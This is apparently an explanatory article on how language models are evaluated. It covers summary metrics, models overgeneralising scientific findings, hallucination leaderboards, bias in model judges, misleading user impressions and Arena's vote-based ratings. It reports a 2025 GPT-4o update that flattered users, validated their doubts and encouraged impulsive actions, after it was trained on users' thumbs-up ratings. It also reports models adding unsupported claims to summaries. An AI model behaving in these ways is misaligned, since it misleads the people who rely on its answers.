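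Readers' votes have weaknesses too. All three readers agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles. GPT-3 also wrote more, averaging about 68 words per CNN summary, compared with 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0. *DecipherPref* (2023) reports that human evaluators tend to favour longer news summaries because they give more detail. That preference is reasonable, but it means a developer can gain votes by making summaries longer.

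Researchers have since added metrics that compare meanings instead of exact words. BERTScore, for example, turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects how people use it, so "rejected" and "turned down" can count as similar. But "accepted" and "rejected" also appear in similar sentences, so the metric may not distinguish them well.

ROUGE is still in use, often alongside BERTScore. On *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark of scientific summaries, models score about 23 to 29% on ROUGE-L and 87 to 89% on BERTScore. *SciZoom* concludes that the models capture the core meaning but struggle to reproduce precise scientific phrasing. However, the two scales are not comparable. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, every model scored between 85 and 90% on BERTScore, including the ones readers disliked, so a score of 88% is weak evidence of how much meaning a summary has kept. *SciZoom* also reports that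 DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, did no better than the best models with 7 or 8 billion. The paper interprets this as a sign that the task is hard, but the metrics may not detect the larger model's advantages.

### What makes a summary good, and who can tell?

A good summary is faithful, meaning that every claim in it follows from the source. It also covers the points that matter, is readable, and suits the person who will use it. A summary can have some of these qualities and lack others, as in an example from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). A medical trial found that weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug in its summary as "an effective and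 safe treatment option" for this group.

The summary is easy to read, but it leaves out the doses, the 26-week period and the result for body mass index. It also adds a safety claim that is not in the trial's conclusion. A reader who has only the summary cannot detect these problems. A doctor might suspect that something is missing, but would have to open the paper to find out what.

| Quality | Automatic metrics | Model judges | Ordinary readers |
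|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | ROUGE barely detects errors; specialised detectors catch some | Catch many errors if they have the source | Can tell only by checking the source |
| Complete | Can measure overlap with the points in a reference | Can check if they have the source and know what matters | Cannot see what is missing without the source |
| Readable | Give little evidence | Can judge, but their taste may differ from people's | Can judge directly |
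| Suited to the reader | Give little evidence | Can judge only from a description of the reader | Can judge the style and level, but not whether a useful point is missing |

Faithfulness and usefulness can conflict. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) point out that a model could avoid invented claims by copying out the whole article, which would be perfectly faithful but useless as a summary. People often ask for a summary because they want something easier to read, but in *Not too long do read* (2025), models' very short science summaries could be less readable than the original abstracts, and their length varied greatly.

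Readers also want different things from the same article. Someone following a story about classified documents at Donald Trump's home might want to know only what his former attorney general said. When Goyal and colleagues asked for summaries focused on one person or topic, people preferred GPT-3's version to a specialised model's 70% of the time. Comparing a summary with a reference written for a general audience can't measure how well it meets such a specific request.

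### How often do models overstate research?

Peters and Chin-Yee examined one kind of unfaithfulness in detail. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals, and looked for conclusions that were broader than the original. They counted three kinds of change:

- from a claim about a particular group or number of people to a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"
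- from the past tense to the present
- from a description of results to a recommendation

The table gives the percentage of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained such a broad conclusion when the original did not. The plain prompt only asked for a summary, while the accuracy prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
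| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for three of these models, especially DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee tested only one wording of this request, so a more specific instruction, such as one to keep the sample and dates, might work better. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 was associated with far fewer broad conclusions.

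The researchers also compared three models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times as likely to contain broad conclusions. But 4.85 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. If 30% of the expert summaries contained a broad conclusion, this ratio would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the share. The comparison may also be slightly unfair, because nobody told the models that they were writing for doctors.

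The bigger difficulty is that a summary can be marked down for a change of tense alone. One study reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower rate of certain cancers in adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with a lower rate, kept the reference to adults with obesity, and was marked down. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown by type for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense, for every model and prompt. Some of these summaries also lost an important limit, but the headline rates combine them with summaries in which only the tense changed. The rates are good evidence that models differ in how closely they follow the original wording, but weaker evidence of how often they would mislead a reader. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

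The effect of wording depends partly on the reader. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees rated 18 research conclusions. Each conclusion appeared in an unqualified form, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Laypeople thought the unqualified claims applied more broadly and were more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings than laypeople. A scientist may therefore approve a sentence that a lay reader will interpret too broadly, and a model judge may be even less likely to mark it down.

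Readers may also have contributed to the problem. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may prefer confident, widely applicable statements to cautious ones. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, training on user judgement can make summaries less faithful, because raters reward confident claims without seeing the limits that the summary omitted.

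### Can a leaderboard count invented claims?

Several organisations now rank models by how often they "hallucinate", which in a summary means making claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support. One of the best-known rankings comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. The current version uses more than 7,700 unpublished articles on subjects including law, medicine and sport. Each model must summarise every article in at most a fifth of its length, using only information in the text. Vectara's detection program then gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

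At the launch in late 2025, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led with a rate of 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. With so many articles, the sampling error on a rate of 10% is only about 0.7 points either way, so chance explains very little of these differences. The main uncertainty is whether the detector is right.

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, tested an earlier, open version of the detector against human judgement. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unfaithful summaries a detector catches and the share of faithful ones it passes, so a coin toss would score 50%. The detector scored 76.6% on summaries by older models, but only 52.6% on FaithBench, a set of summaries by ten newer models. The FaithBench score is lower than it would be on typical text,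 because FaithBench's creators chose its 75 articles because detectors, including this one, disagreed about their summaries.

The ranking was also unreliable. Ten models form 45 pairs, and Vectara's earlier leaderboard put 16 of those pairs in the opposite order to the human annotators. Tamber and colleagues then built FaithJudge, a model judge that is given human-marked summaries of an article before it marks a new summary of the same article. It reversed only six pairs. On individual summaries, it caught 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful summaries. But before evaluators can use it on new material, people must mark several summaries of every article.

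False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose a model invents something in 5% of its summaries, and a detector catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the sound ones. The measured rate is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75%, and more than half of that is false alarms. Now suppose a second model is equally faithful but rewords its sources more freely, so the detector flags 10% of its sound summaries. Its measured rate is 13.5%, which makes it look much less reliable purely because of its style. Goyal and colleagues saw signs of this in 2022, when GPT-3 scored low on several factuality metrics although the researchers rarely found errors in its summaries.

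Differences in style could therefore explain some of the strong models' poor results on Vectara's leaderboard, but those models may also add more outside knowledge. FaithBench's annotators labelled additions "benign" when they were true but absent from the article. Someone new to a subject might welcome such background, but a lawyer who needs to know what a contract contains would not.

A different definition of hallucination can change which model ranks first. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* ranked two versions of GPT-5 first and second among 37 models. It tested them in Chinese and combined faithfulness to a text with errors about the world, so it doesn't contradict Vectara's result. A person choosing a model to summarise documents would need separate results for faithfulness.

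### Do model judges share readers' taste?

An evaluator can ask a model judge about more than faithfulness, for example by giving it the source, describing the intended reader, and asking whether anything important is missing. An early test, *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023), found that ChatGPT sometimes agreed with people better than existing metrics did, but that the result depended heavily on the prompt. The prompt still mattered for GPT-4o, a later model. In Tamber and colleagues' tests on one set of human-marked summaries, its balanced accuracy at finding hallucinations ranged from 76% to 85%, depending on the prompt and on whether it checked whole summaries or one claim at a time.

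Judges can also favour a text for reasons unrelated to its quality. Some prefer the answer they see first and others the one they see last, so Wu and colleagues ran their translation comparisons in both orders. Judges may also favour longer answers. People often do too, so agreement with human votes doesn't rule out this bias. A word limit or a comparison between texts of similar length is a better safeguard.

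The third common bias is that judges favour their own output or style. Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard tries to reduce this by combining judges from three developers. But the bias does not always decide the ranking. When Tamber and colleagues had three models judge a group of models that included all three, none put itself first. OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick both favoured Gemini 2.0 Flash, which put o3-mini slightly ahead of itself.

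Even without these biases, a model judge may choose different texts from the ones readers prefer. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance and the open-source group M-A-P, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. The researchers removed texts with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length, so that the remaining pairs would differ mostly in creativity, style and emotional effect. Three trained annotators scored each text, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two annotators preferred the same text. Fourteen model judges then chose the better text in each pair and agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing.

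The judges differed considerably, although the researchers call this average result no better than chance. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro agreed with the annotators on 68.7% of the English pairs, far more than guessing would produce. OpenAI's o3 agreed on only 42.0% of the 600 Chinese pairs, about four standard errors below 50%, so it tended to prefer the texts that people liked less.

Most of these texts were stories, advertisements, jokes and other writing quite unlike a summary. In the closest category, functional documents, which includes abstracts and meeting minutes, the judges' average agreement was about 62% in English and 47% in Chinese. These results don't measure whether judges can spot a false claim, and the models date from 2025. But the results are a reason to doubt a judge's verdict on how well a summary reads until someone has compared its choices with those of the intended readers.

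Some judges do much better with suitable training or examples. A small model trained to explain its reasoning before choosing agreed with the annotators on 81.8% of the English pairs, although two similar models agreed on only 57% and 63%. For faithfulness, human-marked examples raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench from at most 69% to 84%. o3-mini improved because people had already read the sources and marked the errors.

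## How far can one user's impression be trusted?

The people who marked errors for FaithBench had the source articles in front of them and instructions to follow. Most people who judge a model have neither, and form an opinion after using it for their own work for a few days. Users have caught faults this way that AI companies' own tests missed, but they have also been wrong about whether an AI tool was saving them time.

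### What can users notice that tests miss?

A benchmark covers only the tasks and faults its designers thought of. Users bring their own files, standards and vague requests, and they often work with a model for hours. When Itzhak and colleagues asked their 51 respondents what benchmarks fail to measure, the most common answer was how well a model fits the user's workflow and style. Others named clarity, trust, stability and the handling of ambiguous requests. The respondents' own tests mostly targeted the same qualities. For example, some ran a prompt several times to see whether the answer changed.

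Heavy users also have a good chance of seeing rare faults. If a model ignores an instruction in one request out of 20, someone who makes 60 such requests has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95^60). A benchmark may never include that kind of instruction.

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms that they were right, although the company's staff and tests did not reproduce the problems at first. One cause was a bug that appeared only when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. From then on, the program deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, so Claude repeated itself and seemed forgetful. The bug had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automatic test and the staff's own use of the product.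 A benchmark that runs each task from start to finish without a long break would have missed it too.

Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It says that users who sent specific, reproducible examples helped it find the faults.

### The GPT-4o update that felt "slightly off"

In one case OpenAI has described, a few testers' impressions were a better guide than its formal tests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

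OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. Offline tests measured the model on fixed tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. Experienced model designers also did extended vibe checks.

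The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the release because of that feeling alone. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. The training and the A/B test may therefore have shared a weakness, since both favored answers that users liked when they read them.

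Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That seems right for this launch, but it is weaker evidence that impressions can be trusted in general. The testers had sensed a problem without identifying it, and some were more worried about the change in tone. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how reliable such doubts are.

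The testers were also specialists who knew OpenAI's written guidelines on how its models should behave. Unlike them, the ordinary users in the A/B test had a favourable impression of the update. The formal test results happened to match the users' impression, which was wrong.

OpenAI promised to let concerns like those the testers raised block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. Once the company knew what had felt wrong, it could measure the problem in later models.

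### Why do impressions go wrong?

Most informal tests are small. Suppose a user would prefer model A's answer to model B's on 60% of their tasks. If they try only five tasks, they will still prefer B's answer on at least three about 32% of the time.

Failures are easier to remember than successes. Suppose two models each fail one task in ten. After a user has tried ten tasks with each, there is a 45% chance that only one of them has failed. If that failure deleted a file, the user may avoid the model for months, although the two are equally good. A perfect record is also weak evidence. A model that makes a serious mistake in 14% of jobs still has about a 5% chance of completing 20 jobs in a row without one.

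What people know or believe about a model can also affect their judgement of it. Morabito (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six language models on three tasks. Before starting, each saw a web page that described the model's ability accurately, overstated it or understated it. The description changed how people rated the model and how they worked with it, but not how well they did the tasks. Those who read an exaggerated description rated the model higher and gave it more direct orders.

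*The human-authorship halo* (2025) found a similar effect for literary passages. Readers chose the AI-written version 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped. In an earlier experiment, reported in Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023), two groups used the same mental health chatbot, built on GPT-3, after hearing different descriptions of it. Most people who had heard that the chatbot was caring agreed afterwards that it was, while those who had heard that it had no motives said it had none.

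Labels don't always affect people's ratings. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated AI-written relationship advice above human advice whichever label it carried. But 31% of the participants failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may have paid little attention to the label.

Users can also blame a model for changes in the product around it. The bug in Claude Code was one of three changes that caused the complaints in 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the program appear frozen. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Wider tests later showed that this instruction lowered one score by 3%. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were justified but that the harness, not the models, was to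 blame.

Users may not know which version of a model they tried. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, ChatGPT chose automatically between stronger and weaker versions. Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), pointed out that a user who asked for "GPT-5" could get one of the best models available or one of the worst, and that the model could change within a conversation. GPT-5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index with high reasoning effort, but below the older GPT-4.1 with minimal effort. Some of the anger at the launch also had little to do with the model's ability. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who had grown attached to GPT-4o's personality and felt its removal as a personal loss.

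Pleasing answers are harder to guard against, because hiding the model's name doesn't make them less pleasing. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever a user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. In the study, 2,610 people talked to it, some of them under a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warnings changed people's view of the chatbot but not its influence on them. The study concerned people's own conduct, not their choice of model, but it suggests that knowing about flattery is not enough to resist it. Style also affects the votes of large crowds.

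### The developers who thought AI had made them faster

Experienced programmers have also misjudged time, which should be easier to judge than quality. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, which also ran the study of maintainers' decisions. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed AI on 136 tasks and forbade it on 110. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

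| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The margin of error for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers' estimate after the trial was wrong by 22 percentage points.

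The developers were fairly good at estimating time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is hard to observe because a developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted less than 44% of the code it generated. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Easier work may feel faster, but METR found no clear evidence on whether this explained the result.

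The trial's measured slowdown also depends on self-reports, because the developers reported their own working times, although they logged each task separately and METR could check many of the times against recordings. The tasks done with AI were also slightly harder, and without an adjustment for this, the slowdown would have been 34%. Becker and colleagues got similar results when they calculated the effect in other ways.

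The setting was also unfavourable to AI, because the developers knew their projects very well and those projects averaged more than a million lines of code. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that 96 Google engineers did a set task about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error. The METR trial is therefore better evidence that users can misjudge the benefit of AI than that AI slowed programmers down in general.

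METR's study is also only indirect evidence about choosing between models, because it compared working with AI to working without it. A developer who overestimates the time saved by every model to the same degree could still pick the best one. The error matters more when someone is deciding whether a model is worth using at all.

### Does this still hold with newer tools?

The slowdown found in METR's first experiment probably no longer holds. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues estimate in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that AI cut completion times by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both margins of error include zero, running from 38% shorter to 9% longer for the original developers and from 15% shorter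 to 9% longer for the new ones.

The true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. A cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may have made this worse. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers the new data very weak evidence of how much.

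Later evidence also suggests a speed-up. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He started from the company's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagree with his estimate, which assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal evidence, most of which Anthropic did not let METR publish. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks.

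The second experiment does not show whether users still overestimate the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The two can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week but gain little from having it.

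METR suspects that some of these answers are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample is not representative. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had compared developers' estimates with measured results for the same people, its own 2025 trial. So users who say that current tools make them faster are probably right, but their estimates of the speedup deserve less trust.

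### How can an impression become evidence?

A user who suspects that one model is better can test the idea with a small private experiment:

1. Choose the tasks before trying either model, for example by taking every fifth job from last month's work. This avoids picking tasks that favour one of them.
2. Write down what makes an answer better and what counts as a serious error.
3. Run both models on every task with the same instructions, files and number of attempts, and note the exact version and settings.
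4. Have someone else, or a short program, remove the models' names and shuffle the order of the answers separately for each task.
5. Record a win for one answer or a tie, with a reason, before revealing any names.
6. Count the wins.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, used much of this design to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5. It labelled the models "A" and "B" at random for each conversation. Evaluators assessed both on 13 qualities, such as tone and emotional intelligence, wrote down their reasons, and gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale.

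A comparison that hides the models' names can still be unreliable if the results are gathered carelessly. During the argument over GPT-5, an anonymous user built a website where visitors could choose between unlabelled answers from GPT-5 and GPT-4o. VentureBeat reports that the results people posted on social media were split. But people chose whether to post, and those who got a surprising result may have been more likely to.

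The number of tasks depends on how small a difference the user wants to detect. If two models are equally good, each should win half of the decisive comparisons, meaning those that don't end in a tie. Suppose the better one would actually win a share p of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with only a 5% risk of declaring a winner when the models are equal, the user needs about

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

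decisive comparisons. For a 60% win rate, this is (0.980 + 0.412)² / 0.1², or about 194. The better model would then have to win about 111 of them for the result to count as significant.

| True win rate of the better model | Decisive comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Few informal tests include anywhere near 194 comparisons. With ten comparisons, a model needs at least nine wins for a significant result, and a model with a true win rate of 60% will get that many only about 5% of the time. Two equal models would produce a split of eight to two or wider about 11% of the time, though eight wins out of ten may feel decisive.

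A full test also takes a lot of work. The six graduate students who checked answers for Itzhak and colleagues each managed 12 coding comparisons in about an hour. At that rate, 194 comparisons would take about 16 hours. If a quarter ended in ties, the user would need about 259 comparisons, which would take nearly 22 hours. A company choosing a model for hundreds of employees might find this worthwhile. Someone choosing for themselves can reasonably settle for 20 to 50 comparisons and look only for a large difference, since a model that wins 55% of the time may not be worth switching to.

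The user should decide in advance how many comparisons to make. If they check for a significant result after every 20 comparisons and stop as soon as they find one, they will declare a winner between two equal models about one time in five by the 200th comparison. The tasks should also differ, because twenty versions of one request mostly show how the models handle that request.

A win rate doesn't show whether either model is good enough, so the user should also count serious errors. A blind comparison of single answers can't test a long session, which is where Claude Code's bug appeared. For long sessions, the user can adapt METR's method by listing jobs in advance and flipping a coin to assign each one to a model. The models' names will usually be visible, so the user should record things that depend less on taste, such as working time, corrections and whether a colleague accepted the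 result. They should log the time as they work, because METR's developers misjudged the time saved when they looked back.

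## Does pooling many users' votes give a better measure?

It takes about 194 decisive comparisons to detect a model that wins 60% of the time, which is more than most people will make on their own. Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, pools the votes of many people. It was first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. A visitor to its website types a request, compares two models' answers blind, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. By June 2026, visitors had completed more than 10 million of these comparisons, which Arena calls battles, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

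Over thousands of votes, luck largely averages out. Visitors also keep writing new requests, so a developer can't simply train a model on a fixed set of questions and answers. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the voters share. The people who liked OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would probably have voted for it on Arena too.

### How votes become a rating

A plain win rate would be unfair, because a model that meets weak opponents wins more often. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks sports teams and players of online games. It gives each model a rating R and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

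P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

The number 400 comes from Elo, the rating system used in chess. If A is 100 points ahead of B, A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

A program finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most likely. The ratings let readers compare two models even if no user has compared them directly. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time.

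Pooling votes works only under certain conditions, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sets out. The recorded battles have to be a fair sample of how each model performs. Preferences have to be consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also tends to beat C. A chain of battles has to connect every model to every other one.

The ratings have a margin of error too. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points. After 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires, a win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the rating has a standard error of about 11 points. A ten-point lead at that stage could easily be due to chance. Even if the lead is real, the leading model would win only about 51 votes in 100, and few users would notice the difference.

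### What does style control remove?

Voters may favour long answers with headings, lists and bold type. Arena's remedy, called style control, adds these features to the regression that produces the ratings. In simplified form, the rating gap in the formula becomes

(R_A − R_B) + w × (difference in length) + similar terms for formatting

where w is the number of rating points that extra length is worth. The same two models produce answers of different lengths from one request to the next, so the regression can estimate w by checking whether each model wins more often when its answer is unusually long.

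Suppose model A beats model B 64% of the time, a lead of 100 points. A's answers are typically 50% longer than B's, and the votes show that the extra length accounts for 30 of those points. Style control reduces A's lead to 70 points, which means A's expected win rate would be about 60% if both models wrote answers of the same length. A developer can then no longer raise its model's ranking just by making the model write longer answers.

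However, the regression doesn't show why people preferred the longer answers. One answer to a cooking question may be longer because it opens with three sentences of praise for the dish, and another because it gives the oven temperature that the other answer in its pair left out. Votes for either one raise w, and style control then lowers both models' scores. To find out whether voters were right to prefer the longer answers, researchers would need evidence beyond the votes, such as an expert's check of the answers or a record of whether the dish turned out well.

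Style control also adjusts only for features that a program can count, so a warm tone or agreement with the user's opinions could still win votes. The adjusted ranking estimates which model people would prefer if the answers looked alike, rather than which one they preferred as the answers were written, and neither ranking measures quality directly.

### Llama 4 and the advantage of private tests

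In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled this version experimental, but many users assumed it was the model they could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the public model was more concise and lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the public version to the site. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised "to optimize for human preference". The votes may have accurately recorded what people liked, but they were for a different model from the one users could download.

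Later that month, Singh and colleagues published a wider investigation. They combined records of about 2 million battles involving 243 models, and collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before launching Llama 4, while Google had tested ten. Developers could see the results of these tests but did not have to publish them.

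Private testing can raise a score through luck alone when a developer picks the best of several variants. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what 1,200 votes would give. The highest of the ten ratings will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too high, so the winning variant will appear about 15 points better than it is. With 27 variants, the expected boost is about 20 points.

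Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to the real leaderboard under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is correct, and a 17-point gap between them is unremarkable when the standard error of the difference is about 15 points. But the objection doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who could keep the lower score private would have gained four places by chance.

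The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues estimated a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, though elsewhere in the paper they estimate about 100 points from testing ten. LMArena replies that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores differ, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives about 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible if the variants are equally good.

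If the variants really differ, the gain can be larger, but part of it is genuine. If their true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten will appear about 22 points above average, and about half of that will be real. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. This is fair if the developer releases the winning variant and the qualities that win votes are also the ones its users need. Neither condition is guaranteed, and the release of Llama 4 did not meet the first.

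### Who gets the most battles and data?

Developers also learn from the requests and votes that Arena collects. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Developers who test more variants get more data. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, their share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

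LMArena disputes Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the total, and puts it at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Including models with downloadable weights brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

More battles make a model's rating more precise, but not necessarily higher. The concern is that developers can train on the data. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses a model judge, so the result doesn't show how many human votes the trained model would win. It does show that a model can become much better at Arena-style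 requests without improving similarly elsewhere.

Another complaint is that Arena stops showing many models. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models that it had almost entirely stopped showing, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A model that is no longer shown keeps a rating based on past opponents and requests. If visitors now ask harder questions, that rating may be a poor guide to how the model would do against current ones. This matters most to someone considering an older or open model, and less to someone choosing between two recent models that are still regularly compared.

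Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge. They say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was getting few battles. LMArena denies favouritism. It says that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, which suggests that the policy, though nominally open to all developers, mainly benefited companies with many models to test.

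### What Arena has changed since

Arena has since tightened several rules. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, introduced a public list of retired models. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. A developer also can't stop a public model's test once it has begun.

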